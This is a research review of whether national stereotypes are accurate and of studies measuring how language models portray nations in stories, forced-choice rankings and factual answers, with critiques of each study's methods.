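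A follow-up by McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013), *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, used 3,323 new raters in 26 cultures and again found only a weak relationship, though it was not quite zero. Discover Magazine's article of the same name counted 13 significant results in 65 comparisons, when chance would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold.

### Are the measurements any better than the beliefs?

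A stereotype could be accurate and still fail the test if the personality measurements are wrong. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan, 2008) argues that this happened. People judge themselves and their friends against those around them, so someone who arrives exactly on time in a country where everyone arrives early may report being a bit careless. Heine and colleagues therefore used behavioural and demographic predictors of conscientiousness, which don't depend on what people think of themselves. These predictors correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with how people rated themselves or their acquaintances.

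Terracciano and colleagues had anticipated the objection that people compare themselves with their compatriots. If people did only that, every nation would have about the same average, yet the averages differ, and different methods of measurement produce similar differences. This shows that these comparisons don't erase all national differences, but the remaining differences could still put nations in the wrong order. The evidence from Heine and colleagues is also limited, since it covers only one of the five traits.

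Questionnaires can mislead in other ways. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) explains that Japan's measured conscientiousness may be too low, because Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale and Asians are less likely to exaggerate their good qualities. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), who defend the measurements, acknowledge such problems in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*. They mention a question about enjoying roller coasters, which is meant to measure excitement seeking. Few Filipinos said they enjoyed them, probably because the Philippines has few roller coasters.

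Hřebíčková and colleagues found that the correlation between beliefs and self-descriptions depends heavily on the method. Terracciano and colleagues had measured beliefs with a 30-item questionnaire and real people's traits with a 240-item one. In five Central European countries, the median correlation was −0.09 with different questionnaires, but 0.24 when both groups filled in the short one. Hřebíčková and colleagues then ranked neighbouring countries on each trait and compared the rankings, which gave a median correlation of 0.18 in Central Europe and 0.57 in five countries around the Baltic.

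The critics conclude that national stereotypes are "generally accurate", which seems too strong. In the Baltic countries, the same students described both themselves and a typical person from their country, and people tend to assume that others resemble them. In Central Europe, where different people did the two tasks, only Poland's result was clearly better than chance. The critics have shown that "fictions" was an overstatement, at least for conscientiousness and for some countries, but they haven't shown that beliefs about national character are a good guide to what people are like.

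### Why national stereotypes do worse than others

Jussim has argued for years that psychologists are too quick to call stereotypes false. In *Unasked Questions*, Jussim (2018) accepts that some are inaccurate but calls stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology, citing more than 50 studies that compare beliefs with an outside standard. A researcher might ask a class of 30 students to estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, then correlate the class's average estimates with census figures. When beliefs are averaged this way, nearly all the correlations exceed 0.50, a level that fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology reach.

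But Jussim, who also co-wrote the 2013 follow-up, makes an exception for national character. In the SPSP post, he concedes that these stereotypes are often inaccurate when researchers compare them with personality tests, though they often do better against other standards. Hřebíčková and colleagues put the median correlation between stereotypes and measured personality at 0.74 for age groups, 0.67 for men and women, and 0.12 for nations. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since nearly everyone knows many men, women and old people, while few people know many Indonesians. It can't be the whole reason, because the students in these studies were describing their own compatriots.

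High correlations also don't rule out exaggeration. Suppose that 10%, 12% and 14% of people in three countries smoke, and someone believes the figures are 10%, 40% and 70%. The correlation between belief and fact is 1, but the belief about the third country is 56 percentage points too high. Jussim acknowledges that Americans' beliefs about Democrats and Republicans generally exaggerate real differences.

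One of Jussim's criticisms also applies to research on language models. He accuses psychologists of showing that a mental process *could* cause errors and then assuming that it does. Similarly, the fact that skewed training text and low sampling temperatures could distort a model's account of a nation does not show that they do.

### Common traits and distinctive traits

Bordalo and colleagues offer a theory of how a stereotype can start from a real difference and still mislead. They propose that when people think about a group, the traits that come to mind first are those that are more common in that group than in some comparison group. For a nation, the measure is

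Pr(trait | nation) / Pr(trait | others),

the share of the nation with the trait divided by the share of other people with it. People then overestimate how common the traits with high ratios are. This explains why they think of the Irish as red-haired, although only 10% are, and of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17% are. The theory also allows for accurate stereotypes, such as that the Dutch are tall. Because every such belief starts from a real difference, psychologists say it has a "kernel of truth".

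Suppose 6% of Icelanders work in fishing, compared with 1% of people elsewhere. (These figures are invented.) The ratio is 6, so fishing comes to mind quickly, yet 94% of Icelanders do something else. In a room with 1,000 Icelanders and 1,000 other people, 60 of the 70 fishers would be Icelanders. A fisher in that room has an 86% chance of being Icelandic, but an Icelander has only a 6% chance of being a fisher. People who stereotype Icelanders as fishers confuse these two probabilities.

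The size of the error depends on how much extra weight people give to distinctive traits. A simple model multiplies each share by its ratio and rescales the results to sum to one. Fishing then gets 0.06 × 6 = 0.36, and all other work gets 0.94 × (0.94/0.99) ≈ 0.89. After rescaling, the believed share of fishers is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.89), or about 29%, nearly five times the true 6%.

A stereotype depends as much on the comparison group as on the nation. If people compare Iceland with a neighbour where 5% work in fishing, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the believed share to about 7%, although nothing in Iceland has changed. Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction in the laboratory with groups of everyday objects. When they changed only the comparison group, participants' estimates for the original group shifted towards the features that now distinguished it. In American surveys, people exaggerated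 the differences between Democrats and Republicans most on issues where the ratio was high.

### Do language models exaggerate real differences or invent them?

A low temperature can push a description towards what is most common in a nation, whereas the kernel-of-truth model predicts a push towards what is distinctive. Suppose 9% of Icelanders work in shops, more than in any other job. If a language model's probabilities matched the true shares and it always chose the most likely job, it would make every Icelandic character a shop worker. A model that favoured distinctive jobs would write about fishers instead. OLMo-7B's answers about food and clothing showed some of both tendencies.

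A model could also favour distinctive traits just by copying its training text, because people who write about Iceland have more reason to mention fishing than shops. Even text that isn't about a nation can carry its stereotype. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (2018) examined Canadian and American tweets. Participants judged the personality of someone who would use the most typically Canadian or American words. The differences they perceived closely matched the stereotypes of the two nations (a correlation of 0.85), even though the measured personalities of Canadians and Americans are similar. A model trained on such tweets could learn the stereotype that Canadians are gentle even if no tweet states it.

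*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of stereotypes in people and models, though it doesn't cover nations. The study used five pairs of groups, such as men and women or Republicans and Democrats, and 12 inkblots and abstract artworks chosen because they have no agreed meaning. Zhao and colleagues asked 300 people which objects, concepts and feeling an image brought to mind. Other participants, 300 for each pair of groups, predicted what members of both groups would say. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did the same tasks. Each model then classified answers by group from the words alone, a task on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

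People's own answers revealed little about their group, and guesses of the group based on them were right 46% to 60% of the time. Guesses based on people's predictions of others' answers were right 57% to 79% of the time, and those based on the models' predictions were right 71% to 99.9% of the time. The models' predictions also differed in content from what people had said. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate real tendencies, while models "hallucinate" stereotypes that have no basis in the groups' answers.

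The finding that models draw sharper lines between groups is convincing, but the distinction between exaggerating differences and inventing them is less so. On politics, the guesses about people's own answers were right 49% and 46% of the time, so there was no visible difference to exaggerate. People still predicted one, so they seem to have invented some stereotypes too. The researchers had falsely told them that studies had found differences between the groups, which presumably encouraged this. Using language models as judges may also have widened the gap between models and people, since a model may recognise another model's stereotypes more easily than a person's. Both models are small and well behind today's best.

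An older experiment did test nations. In August 2023, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, told GPT-4 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire, 1,000 times for each combination of country and language (English or Korean). When the simulated Americans answered in English and the simulated Koreans in Korean, the Koreans scored lower on all five traits, as real Koreans had. The table shows the American average minus the Korean average, first in questionnaire points and then in standard deviations.

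| Trait | Real gap (points) | GPT-4's gap (points) | Real gap (SD) | GPT-4's gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 exaggerated four of the five differences when measured in standard deviations but understated four of them when measured in points, because the simulated people varied much less than real ones. This reduced variation also makes nationality seem to explain more than it does. The language of the questionnaire also had a large effect. When the simulated Koreans answered in English, the gap in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 point to 0.14.

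Niszczota and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been repeating stereotypes, but they think this unlikely because national stereotypes are usually inaccurate and so wouldn't reproduce real differences. That argument would be stronger if the experiment had covered many countries and found differences in both directions, but it compared only two countries, and Koreans scored lower on all five traits. High scores on these traits are socially desirable, and the real difference may partly reflect Koreans' greater reluctance to praise themselves. A model that had learned only that Koreans describe themselves modestly would have got the direction of all five differences right.

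## How do generated stories and rankings portray nations?

GPT-2's stories about nations were often openly hostile. In 2023, *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* had the model continue phrases such as "The French people are" 100 times for each of 193 nationalities. A program then scored the tone of each text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). France averaged 0.375 and South Sudan −0.728, with "dead" and "desperate" among the most frequent adjectives for the South Sudanese. News articles from or about South Sudan averaged 0.169. For the five nationalities with the lowest scores, GPT-2's texts scored on average 0.83 points lower than the articles, compared with 0.11 points lower for the five with the highest. Some of that difference arises because nationalities picked for their very low scores will tend to score higher on any other measure, but this is unlikely to explain South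 Sudan's gap of 0.9 points.

In *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, three questions in English and Chinese about the people of each of 195 countries: what stereotypes people have of them, what "we know" about them, and what their strengths and weaknesses are. The model answered at four temperature settings, producing 4,680 texts. Most were positive and very few were offensive. In English, the question about stereotypes produced more of the very negative texts than the other two did, but listing stereotypes on request is different from endorsing them.

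To look for subtler differences, Zhu and colleagues then removed the nationalities from 780 Chinese answers about stereotypes and had three annotators with linguistics degrees pick the friendliest and the most offensive answer in sets of four. The researchers concluded that the answers still reflected real-world biases about nations, and that these biases differed between Chinese and English. ChatGPT rated its own texts as neutral when it scored them one at a time, but largely agreed with the annotators when it compared them in pairs.

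Much newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5, and two large studies from 2026 focus less on tone than on what happens to the characters. A story can portray every Guatemalan character favorably and still make nearly all of them patients.

### Half a million stories set in America

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines 500,000 short stories that earlier researchers collected from five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Such stories also have official uses. In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security finished a pilot in which generative AI played refugees in practice interviews for immigration officers.

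The stories came from 50 pairs of prompts about school, work and personal relationships. One prompt in each pair gave nobody power over anyone else, as in a prompt about an American doctor who works an overtime shift. The other put one character in a stronger position, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each prompt, so half of the 500,000 stories have a stronger and a weaker character.

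Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to identify which character, if any, a nationality belonged to, because a simple search for country names would have mistaken phrases like "Mexican food" and "Michael Jordan" for references to a character's nationality. On 611 examples they had labelled by hand, 98% of the nationalities the model assigned to weaker characters were correct.

Nguyen and colleagues found 9,710 generated stories with a character of non-US nationality or descent. In the stories where characters had unequal positions, 8,919 such characters were in the weaker position and 145 in the stronger one. The researchers conclude that characters with immigrant identities are 61.5 times more likely to be a struggling student, a patient or a borrower than a star student, a doctor or a lender.

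### What the ratio of 61.5 measures

The prompts themselves produce much of that ratio, because they make the stronger character American and leave the weaker one's nationality open. A Kenyan doctor in these stories would also have to be American, and a writer has little reason to mention a second nationality in 100 words. Among the exceptions, Italians account for 42% of the nationalities in the stronger position, and in all but two of those stories the character is teaching someone to cook Italian food.

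Even a writer with no bias could produce a large ratio. Suppose a writer makes 4% of the weaker characters foreign, choosing their countries at random, and mentions foreign ancestry for one in 1,000 American characters. The ratio would be 40, even though the writer treated all foreign countries alike.

The rate per story gives a better idea of what a user would see:

| Character | Stories | Non-US nationality | Rate |
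|---|---|---|---|
| In a story without a power difference | 250,000 | 210 | 0.08% |
| In the stronger position | 250,000 | 145 | 0.06% |
| In the weaker position | 250,000 | 8,919 | 3.6% |

The published subtotals fall 450 short of 9,710, so these rates are approximate. They are also too low, because the count leaves out characters whose origin appears only in a name or a city, such as someone "from Cairo". Still, more than 96% of the weaker characters had no stated foreign nationality.

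The prompts for stories without a power difference also call the characters American, which weakens the claim that the models leave immigrants out of these stories. Nguyen and colleagues report that immigrants appear in 1.8% of the ones that mention a foreign country, whereas 14.3% of the US population was born abroad. Across all stories without a power difference, the share is only 0.08%. But a very short story about an American doctor on an overtime shift may never mention where she was born.

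### Patients, friends and trainees

The prompts put every foreign nationality at the same disadvantage, so they can't explain differences *between* foreign nationalities. The models assigned the roles of patient, friend and trainee, and these assignments differed greatly by country.

For each country with more than 15 characters, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how its characters were spread across 150 possible parts. Fifty were in stories without a power difference, and stories with one had 50 stronger and 50 weaker parts. They grouped countries with similar distributions and calculated the entropy of each group, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of characters in each part. The last column shows 2 to the power *H*, which is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally common parts that would give the same entropy.

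| Countries | Most common part | Share | Entropy | Equivalent number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom a software developer mentors | 59.3% | 2.75 | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Doctor's patient | 57.5% | 2.90 | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Nurse's patient | 50.5% | 2.97 | 8 |
| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, UK | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 4.27 | 19 |
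| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 4.66 | 25 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare these entropies with a maximum of 7.23, which would mean 150 equally common parts. Their prompts made 100 of those parts very unlikely for foreigners, so a fairer maximum is 5.64, for 50 parts. The contrast between the groups remains. Kenyan and Haitian characters were usually ill, while more than three-quarters of the characters from the group that includes France and Brazil appeared in stories about personal relationships, mostly as friends or partners.

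Each entropy pools all the countries in a group, so a large group can look more varied than its individual countries are. If every Italian cooked and every German repaired cars, the two nationalities together would seem more varied than either alone. But the group with Guatemala and Kenya has little variety across eight countries, while the group with China and Mexico has the most variety across only seven. Group size therefore can't be the main reason for the difference.

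The groups do not divide neatly into rich and poor countries. Russians and Ukrainians appear as trainees alongside Indians, and Cubans appear as friends alongside Swedes. The weaker characters also come from both rich and poor countries, with 18.4% from Mexico, 12.4% from France and 12.2% from India.

Some of these choices probably start from real differences. Many Indians work for American software companies, and American doctors are more likely to volunteer in Guatemala than in Sweden. This fits Bordalo and colleagues' theory that people exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group. But most Indians in America are not newly hired programmers, and a few of the stories are hard to trace to any real difference. In one by Claude 2.0, Juan, who has just moved from Mexico, struggles in Spanish class until Sara, the star student, offers to help.

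### When any country can have the stronger part

To test whether the models favour whichever country the prompt names, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, write stories in which the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn. The model wrote 1,500 stories per country (30 for each of 50 prompts), or 292,500 in total.

Only 172 of these stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt, and that character was always in the weaker position. Stories about the United States accounted for 21 of the 172, and the Netherlands came next with six. In the stories about the United States, 1.4% of the weaker characters had a stated foreign nationality, compared with an average of 0.05% in the stories about the other 194 countries, a 27-fold difference.

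This comparison is more informative than the ratio of 61.5, because every prompt names one country and leaves the other character's nationality open. Twenty-one stories is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce so large a gap. America's many immigrants are not enough to explain it either, because Australia has a larger share of immigrants and at most six of its 1,500 stories had a foreign character. GPT-4.1 Nano seems to have learned a plot in which an American helps a foreigner, and it seems to use that plot much less for other nationalities.

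Foreign characters in the weaker position were less than half as common in the newer model's stories, at 1.4% compared with 3.6% for the older models. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the change of model made little difference, but they compare the 1.4% with a rate of 1.8% for the older models. They calculated that rate by dividing the 8,919 such characters by all 500,000 stories, half of which had no weaker character. The drop may be due to the newer model or to the new wording, which replaced "American" with "from the United States".

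With so few foreign characters to study, the researchers examined the language of the stories. They divided the world into the 135 members of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, and the rest, then looked for phrases more typical of one set than the other. Phrases typical of the developing countries included "mango tree", "bustling market", "eyes sparkling" and "new beginnings", while those typical of the other countries included "final exam", "semester end" and "coffee breaks". In a story about an insurance agent in Kabul, insurance was "a foreign concept".

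Mango trees grow in many developing countries, so that phrase may be harmless local detail. The school phrases are more troubling. Every country had the same 50 prompts, 15 of them about school, so the prompts don't explain why exams were more typical of stories for richer countries. But a list of the most distinctive phrases doesn't show how common they are. A phrase could rank near the top if it appeared in one story in 200 for one set of countries and almost never for the other.

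### Harmful associations in ten languages

The models that generated the half-million stories are several generations old. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 much newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in ten languages. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

Each prompt combined one of 79 attributes of the main character, such as a low income or an origin in Southern Asia, with one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to hospital. The model filled in the rest. Each model wrote 2,844 stories of about 200 words in each language, and the 23 models together wrote roughly 650,000. Three language models, two of them among the 23 under test, then read every story and recorded the main character's age, religion, education, region of origin and 15 other characteristics. The majority answer was used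 for each characteristic.

To find associations, Le Jeune and colleagues calculated a measure called lift:

Lift = Pr(*b* | *a*) / Pr(*b*)

*a* is the attribute in the prompt and *b* is one the model added. If 10% of all characters had only a basic education but 24% of Latin American characters did, the lift would be 2.4. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

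To identify harmful associations, the researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). About eight people rated each association, and it counted as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more. When the researchers analysed all the languages together, they found 784 associations, of which 118 were harmful by this standard.

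Region of origin appears in only 14 of the 118 harmful associations that Le Jeune and colleagues list on their website, and only two of those 14 occurred in more than half of the models. The table shows the eight most relevant associations.

| In the prompt | What the model added | Models (of 23) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | From sub-Saharan Africa | 18 | 3.4 |
| From South or Central America | Basic education | 14 | 2.4 |
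| Works in health care | From sub-Saharan Africa | 6 | 3.4 |
| Works in science or technology | From Southern Asia | 4 | 2.5 |
| From Oceania | Basic education | 4 | 2.4 |
| Low income | From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 2.3 |
| Low income | From Northern Africa | 3 | 2.1 |
| From sub-Saharan Africa | Works in agriculture | 2 | 3.4 |

Raters could call a pattern harmful even if it was neither false nor insulting. They objected to the link between Southern Asians and science, which many people would take as praise. They judged separately whether each pattern was common in reality, and most thought the link between sub-Saharan Africans and farming was.

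The models don't seem to be following world statistics when they associate Latin Americans with basic education. The association may be accurate in absolute terms, since "basic" covered everyone who had not gone beyond high school, which probably describes most adults in the region. But lift compares Latin American characters with those from other regions, and sub-Saharan Africans, who have less schooling on average, are not on the harmful list for basic education. The models may instead be drawing on a familiar figure in American writing, the poorly educated Latin American immigrant. They don't always follow stereotypes of Africans either. Six models linked characters from sub-Saharan Africa with science and technology, while two linked them with farming.

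The clearest results on origin concern the language of the prompt. Before running the tests, Le Jeune and colleagues listed the main minority groups among each language's speakers. They then compared how many harmful associations each model made about a group in that language and in other languages. English prompts produced a median of 2.6 more harmful associations per model about Latin Americans and 0.8 more about Southern Asians. French and Italian prompts each produced 1.7 more about sub-Saharan Africans, Dutch prompts 0.75 more about people from the Middle East, and Chinese prompts 0.9 more about South-East Asians.

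The researchers had enough data for 11 such tests on minorities defined by region. Six showed a significant increase, five showed no clear difference, and none showed a decrease. The majority group often fared better. Models made fewer harmful associations about Southern Asians in Hindi and about Latin Americans in Portuguese, but showed no clear difference for Latin Americans in Spanish or for Middle Easterners in Arabic.

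Models thus seem to reproduce the prejudices most familiar to speakers of each language, though some of the pattern may be a statistical effect. In the Hindi stories, 84% of the characters whose origin was clear came from Southern Asia, and a group that common can hardly stand out for any one trait. The tests also have too little data to detect traits linked to groups that almost never appear.

StereoTales has two larger limits as evidence about nations. It divides the world into 11 regions, so Brazil and Haiti count as the same origin, as do Japan and China. The prompt also required the models to reveal details such as the character's ethnicity, education, religion and immigration status in about 200 words, and stereotypes are a quick way to do that. A request for a bedtime story about a girl from Peru includes no such instruction, so the story might contain fewer stereotyped details.

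### A league table of nations

Stories only imply judgements of countries, but Kerche and colleagues asked for them directly in the forced-choice audit of 20.3 million queries. They used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of the main ChatGPT model of early 2025, and made 311 comparisons, such as which place is safer, has better bread or has smellier people. Some covered cities, states and neighbourhoods, and others covered 197 countries and territories. In an instruction that ordinary users wouldn't see, they told the model to reply with only a name and added, "You have to pick one."

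For each question, the model compared every pair of the 197 countries twice, once in each order, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the two answers differed, neither country's score changed. Final scores could therefore range from −196 to 196.

Kerche and colleagues sort the resulting maps into five types of bias:

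| Type of bias | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with plenty of accessible text, mostly in English, do better | France has the "artsiest" people, and much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranks low |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together, such as "smart Finns" | All high-income countries are in the top group for "smarter", and Chad is last |
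| Averaging | The model reduces many different accounts to one simple story | Iran has the best poetry traditions |
| Trope | The model repeats clichés | Costa Rica has the best "vibes" and North Korea the worst |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something that isn't | The United States and Israel rank high for entrepreneurial spirit, possibly because they have many start-ups |

The most striking map shows how the model ranks countries by intelligence. Apart from South Africa and Tunisia, every African country ranks in the middle or lower, and most are in the lowest group. When asked the same question about Brazilian states, the model placed São Paulo near the top and Amazonas and Maranhão far below it. The model may therefore favour rich and much-discussed places in general, not just countries.

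According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the audit, ChatGPT systematically favours wealthier, Western regions. The rankings for intelligence, art and bread fit that pattern, but Iran's high rank for poetry, Nigeria's for music and Costa Rica's for vibes do not. A high rank can still rest on a stereotype, and a country stereotyped as a nation of poets can rank low for nearly everything else.

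The five types describe the maps better than they explain them. Kerche and colleagues couldn't see ChatGPT's training text, and they say that their discussion is interpretive and that the types overlap. For example, they use Persian poetry to illustrate a trope when they define the types, and later as their main example of averaging. They also suggest that a shortage of text can lower a country's rank for art and raise its rank for music, because a few famous names then stand out. That may be true, but it is hard to test because it can explain both a low rank and a high one.

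The researchers also didn't compare the rankings with outside statistics, though they plan to. Such statistics exist for safety but not for "better vibes". A safety ranking that puts Denmark above Haiti is no evidence of bias, but one that puts a country much lower than its crime figures suggest could be.

### Does forced choice reveal a leaning or create one?

OpenAI rejects the method. According to Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego*, a spokesperson said that research "based on forced-choice prompts and older models" doesn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. The company describes ChatGPT as "objective by default". Its objections to the prompts and the older models are reasonable, but the statement Axios quotes doesn't include results showing that newer models have improved.

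There is good evidence that the leanings the audit found were not just a product of its method. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer 97% of the time when the researchers repeated a query. Reversing the order of the countries also corrected for the model's habit, seen in early tests, of always choosing the first country on some questions. Under the final scoring system, this habit would give every country a score of zero. The model wasn't simply choosing the more familiar name either, since North Korea came first for stinginess and last for vibes. Earlier research that Kerche and colleagues cite also found more favourable answers for richer areas when asking about the likability, attractiveness and intelligence of their residents.

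Kerche and colleagues ranked 197 countries by adding up the model's choices between pairs. They found that these choices could be circular, with the model choosing country A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Such answers can't all come from a single hidden list, but they can still be added up to produce a ranking, much as a football league produces a table from circular results. Chad's last place for intelligence is therefore a fair summary of many separate answers, but the model need not contain any judgement that Chad comes last.

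The scores also don't show how strong the leanings are. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which exaggerates slight leanings. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would choose Finland over any other country 55% of the time. At 0.1, it would choose Finland 88% of the time. Finland would then win both versions of 78% of its pairs, lose both versions of 1%, and finish with about 150 points out of 196.

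About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the question was about an insulting trait such as ugliness, stupidity or laziness. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid judging people in this way. The rankings for these questions are therefore based on fewer clear answers than those for safety or political stability.

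One of ChatGPT's ordinary answers suggests that it can favor some countries without naming a best one. When Kerche and colleagues asked it on the website for the best country in the world, it declined to choose and listed several ways to judge. But all the countries it gave as examples were rich, and most were Western. This was only one answer to one question, though it is closer to what users see than millions of one-word replies.

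Forced choice seems to reveal real but often weak associations and turn them into judgments that the model would seldom give otherwise. It can also understate a preference. When Bladon and Bent let chat models reason before choosing between countries, Qwen's preference shrank while Gemma's grew. The audit would be better if it added an option such as "there is no good reason to choose" and reported how often the model chose it.

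Researchers could also check whether the rankings predict how models portray people in ordinary writing. The 292,500 stories by GPT-4.1 Nano already include star students from every country, so researchers could test whether those from Chad seem less able than those from Finland. If they don't, the ranking for intelligence matters much less.

### Missing baselines and newer models

None of the three 2026 studies compares its results with what people would write or choose given the same instructions. The studies show that models portray nations unequally, but not whether models do so more than human writers. American novelists and screenwriters have written about many doctors who go to poor countries, so human stories might cast Guatemalans as patients just as often. The only human-written text in this research is the news articles in the GPT-2 study, which aren't stories.

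It is also unclear how the newest models portray nations, because the most recent ones in StereoTales date from early 2026 and the other two studies used older or much smaller models. More capable models are not necessarily better. In StereoTales, models that users rated more highly made slightly more harmful associations of all kinds (a correlation of 0.48), although the study doesn't report this separately for origin. Nguyen and colleagues and Kerche and colleagues used only English, and StereoTales includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia, where many of the least flattering portrayals are set.

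A small change to the prompts would make a human baseline for the American stories affordable. If people mention foreign nationalities as rarely as the models did, researchers would need about 14,000 human stories to get 500 foreign characters in the weaker position. If they instead asked writers for stories about an American who helps someone from abroad, without specifying the country or the kind of help, 500 stories would be enough for a first comparison. A current model could write another 500 from the same prompt, and researchers could compare how often each nationality appears as a patient, a friend or a trainee in the two sets.

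## When does a dominant view become misinformation?

Misinformation is a false or misleading factual claim, so a skewed portrayal alone isn't enough to show it. For example, a model that casts most Guatemalan characters as patients gives a slanted picture of Guatemala, but its stories contain no factual claim that someone could check and find false. The most common view of a country may also be true, such as that Abuja is Nigeria's capital, and a rare view may be false.

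An answer about a country such as Morocco can go wrong in four ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of error | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "The capital of Morocco is Casablanca." | A reliable record with a different answer |
| Misleading selection | A history of modern Morocco that leaves out French and Spanish rule | True sentences that lead readers to a false conclusion |
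| Contested claim stated as settled | "Western Sahara is part of Morocco." | Informed parties who disagree for reasons that the evidence doesn't settle |
| Gap | The model never learned the literacy rate of a Moroccan province | Failure to give the figure in any language or wording |

A gap in a model's knowledge leads to misinformation when the model guesses wrong instead of saying "I don't know". *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four large models declined fewer than 0.1% of factual questions, whether or not they had the relevant knowledge. Users therefore can't tell a guess from a fact the model has learned.

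### How well-known facts displace correct ones

A model can repeat a popular error simply because many pages in its training text do. Pages that debunk the error usually quote it first, so they repeat its wording too. Post-training can reduce such errors, but only if the raters recognise them.

A true fact can also cause an error if it is much better known than the one the user asked about. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 in Turkish how many people had died in particular Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. Many answers reported 13 Turkish soldiers dead in a cave, confusing the airstrikes with a February 2021 event in which the Kurdish militant group PKK killed 13 Turkish citizens it had abducted. The killings were widely reported in Turkish, but the airstrikes got much less coverage, and the researchers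 found no Turkish news report that gave a death toll for 49 of the 50 strikes.

The full experiment covered those 50 strikes and 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians, all from a database of armed conflicts. The researchers asked about each strike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. GPT-3.5's death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe another event, in the attacker's language. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened, it mentioned dead children six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic.

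A strike has only one death toll, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. This lets us detect misinformation even when nobody knows the true figure, but it doesn't show which answer is false. Where Arabic news reports gave a toll, GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both languages, so the lower Hebrew figures were probably closer to the truth. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model was giving smaller attacks the tolls of more famous ones or of whole campaigns. They found the same pattern when they asked GPT-4 about ten strikes from each conflict, though both models are now long out of date.

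Much newer models make a related mistake with pictures. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models satellite images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. When every building was intact, the models reported damage 7.4% of the time. Naming the place, such as the port of Beirut, raised this rate to 12.6%, even though the images dated from before the disaster and the question didn't mention a disaster. Substituting the name of a place with no well-known disaster lowered the rate to 2.5%, but made the models miss more of the real damage in other images.

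The models had learned accurate information about the 2020 explosion in Beirut, which led them to describe a picture incorrectly. The effect was larger for disasters that the models had learned more about. It depended mostly on naming a specific place, since naming only the country changed the rate by less than two percentage points. But when the question named no place, the models reported more damage in scenes they predicted were in countries affected by conflict.

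### Countries that models know less about

Models make larger errors about poor countries than about rich ones, at least when the question asks for a number. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. They calculated each error as

|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the model's figure and *b* is the World Bank's. If a model gives a country of 10 million people a population of 5 million, the error is 0.5. The average was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

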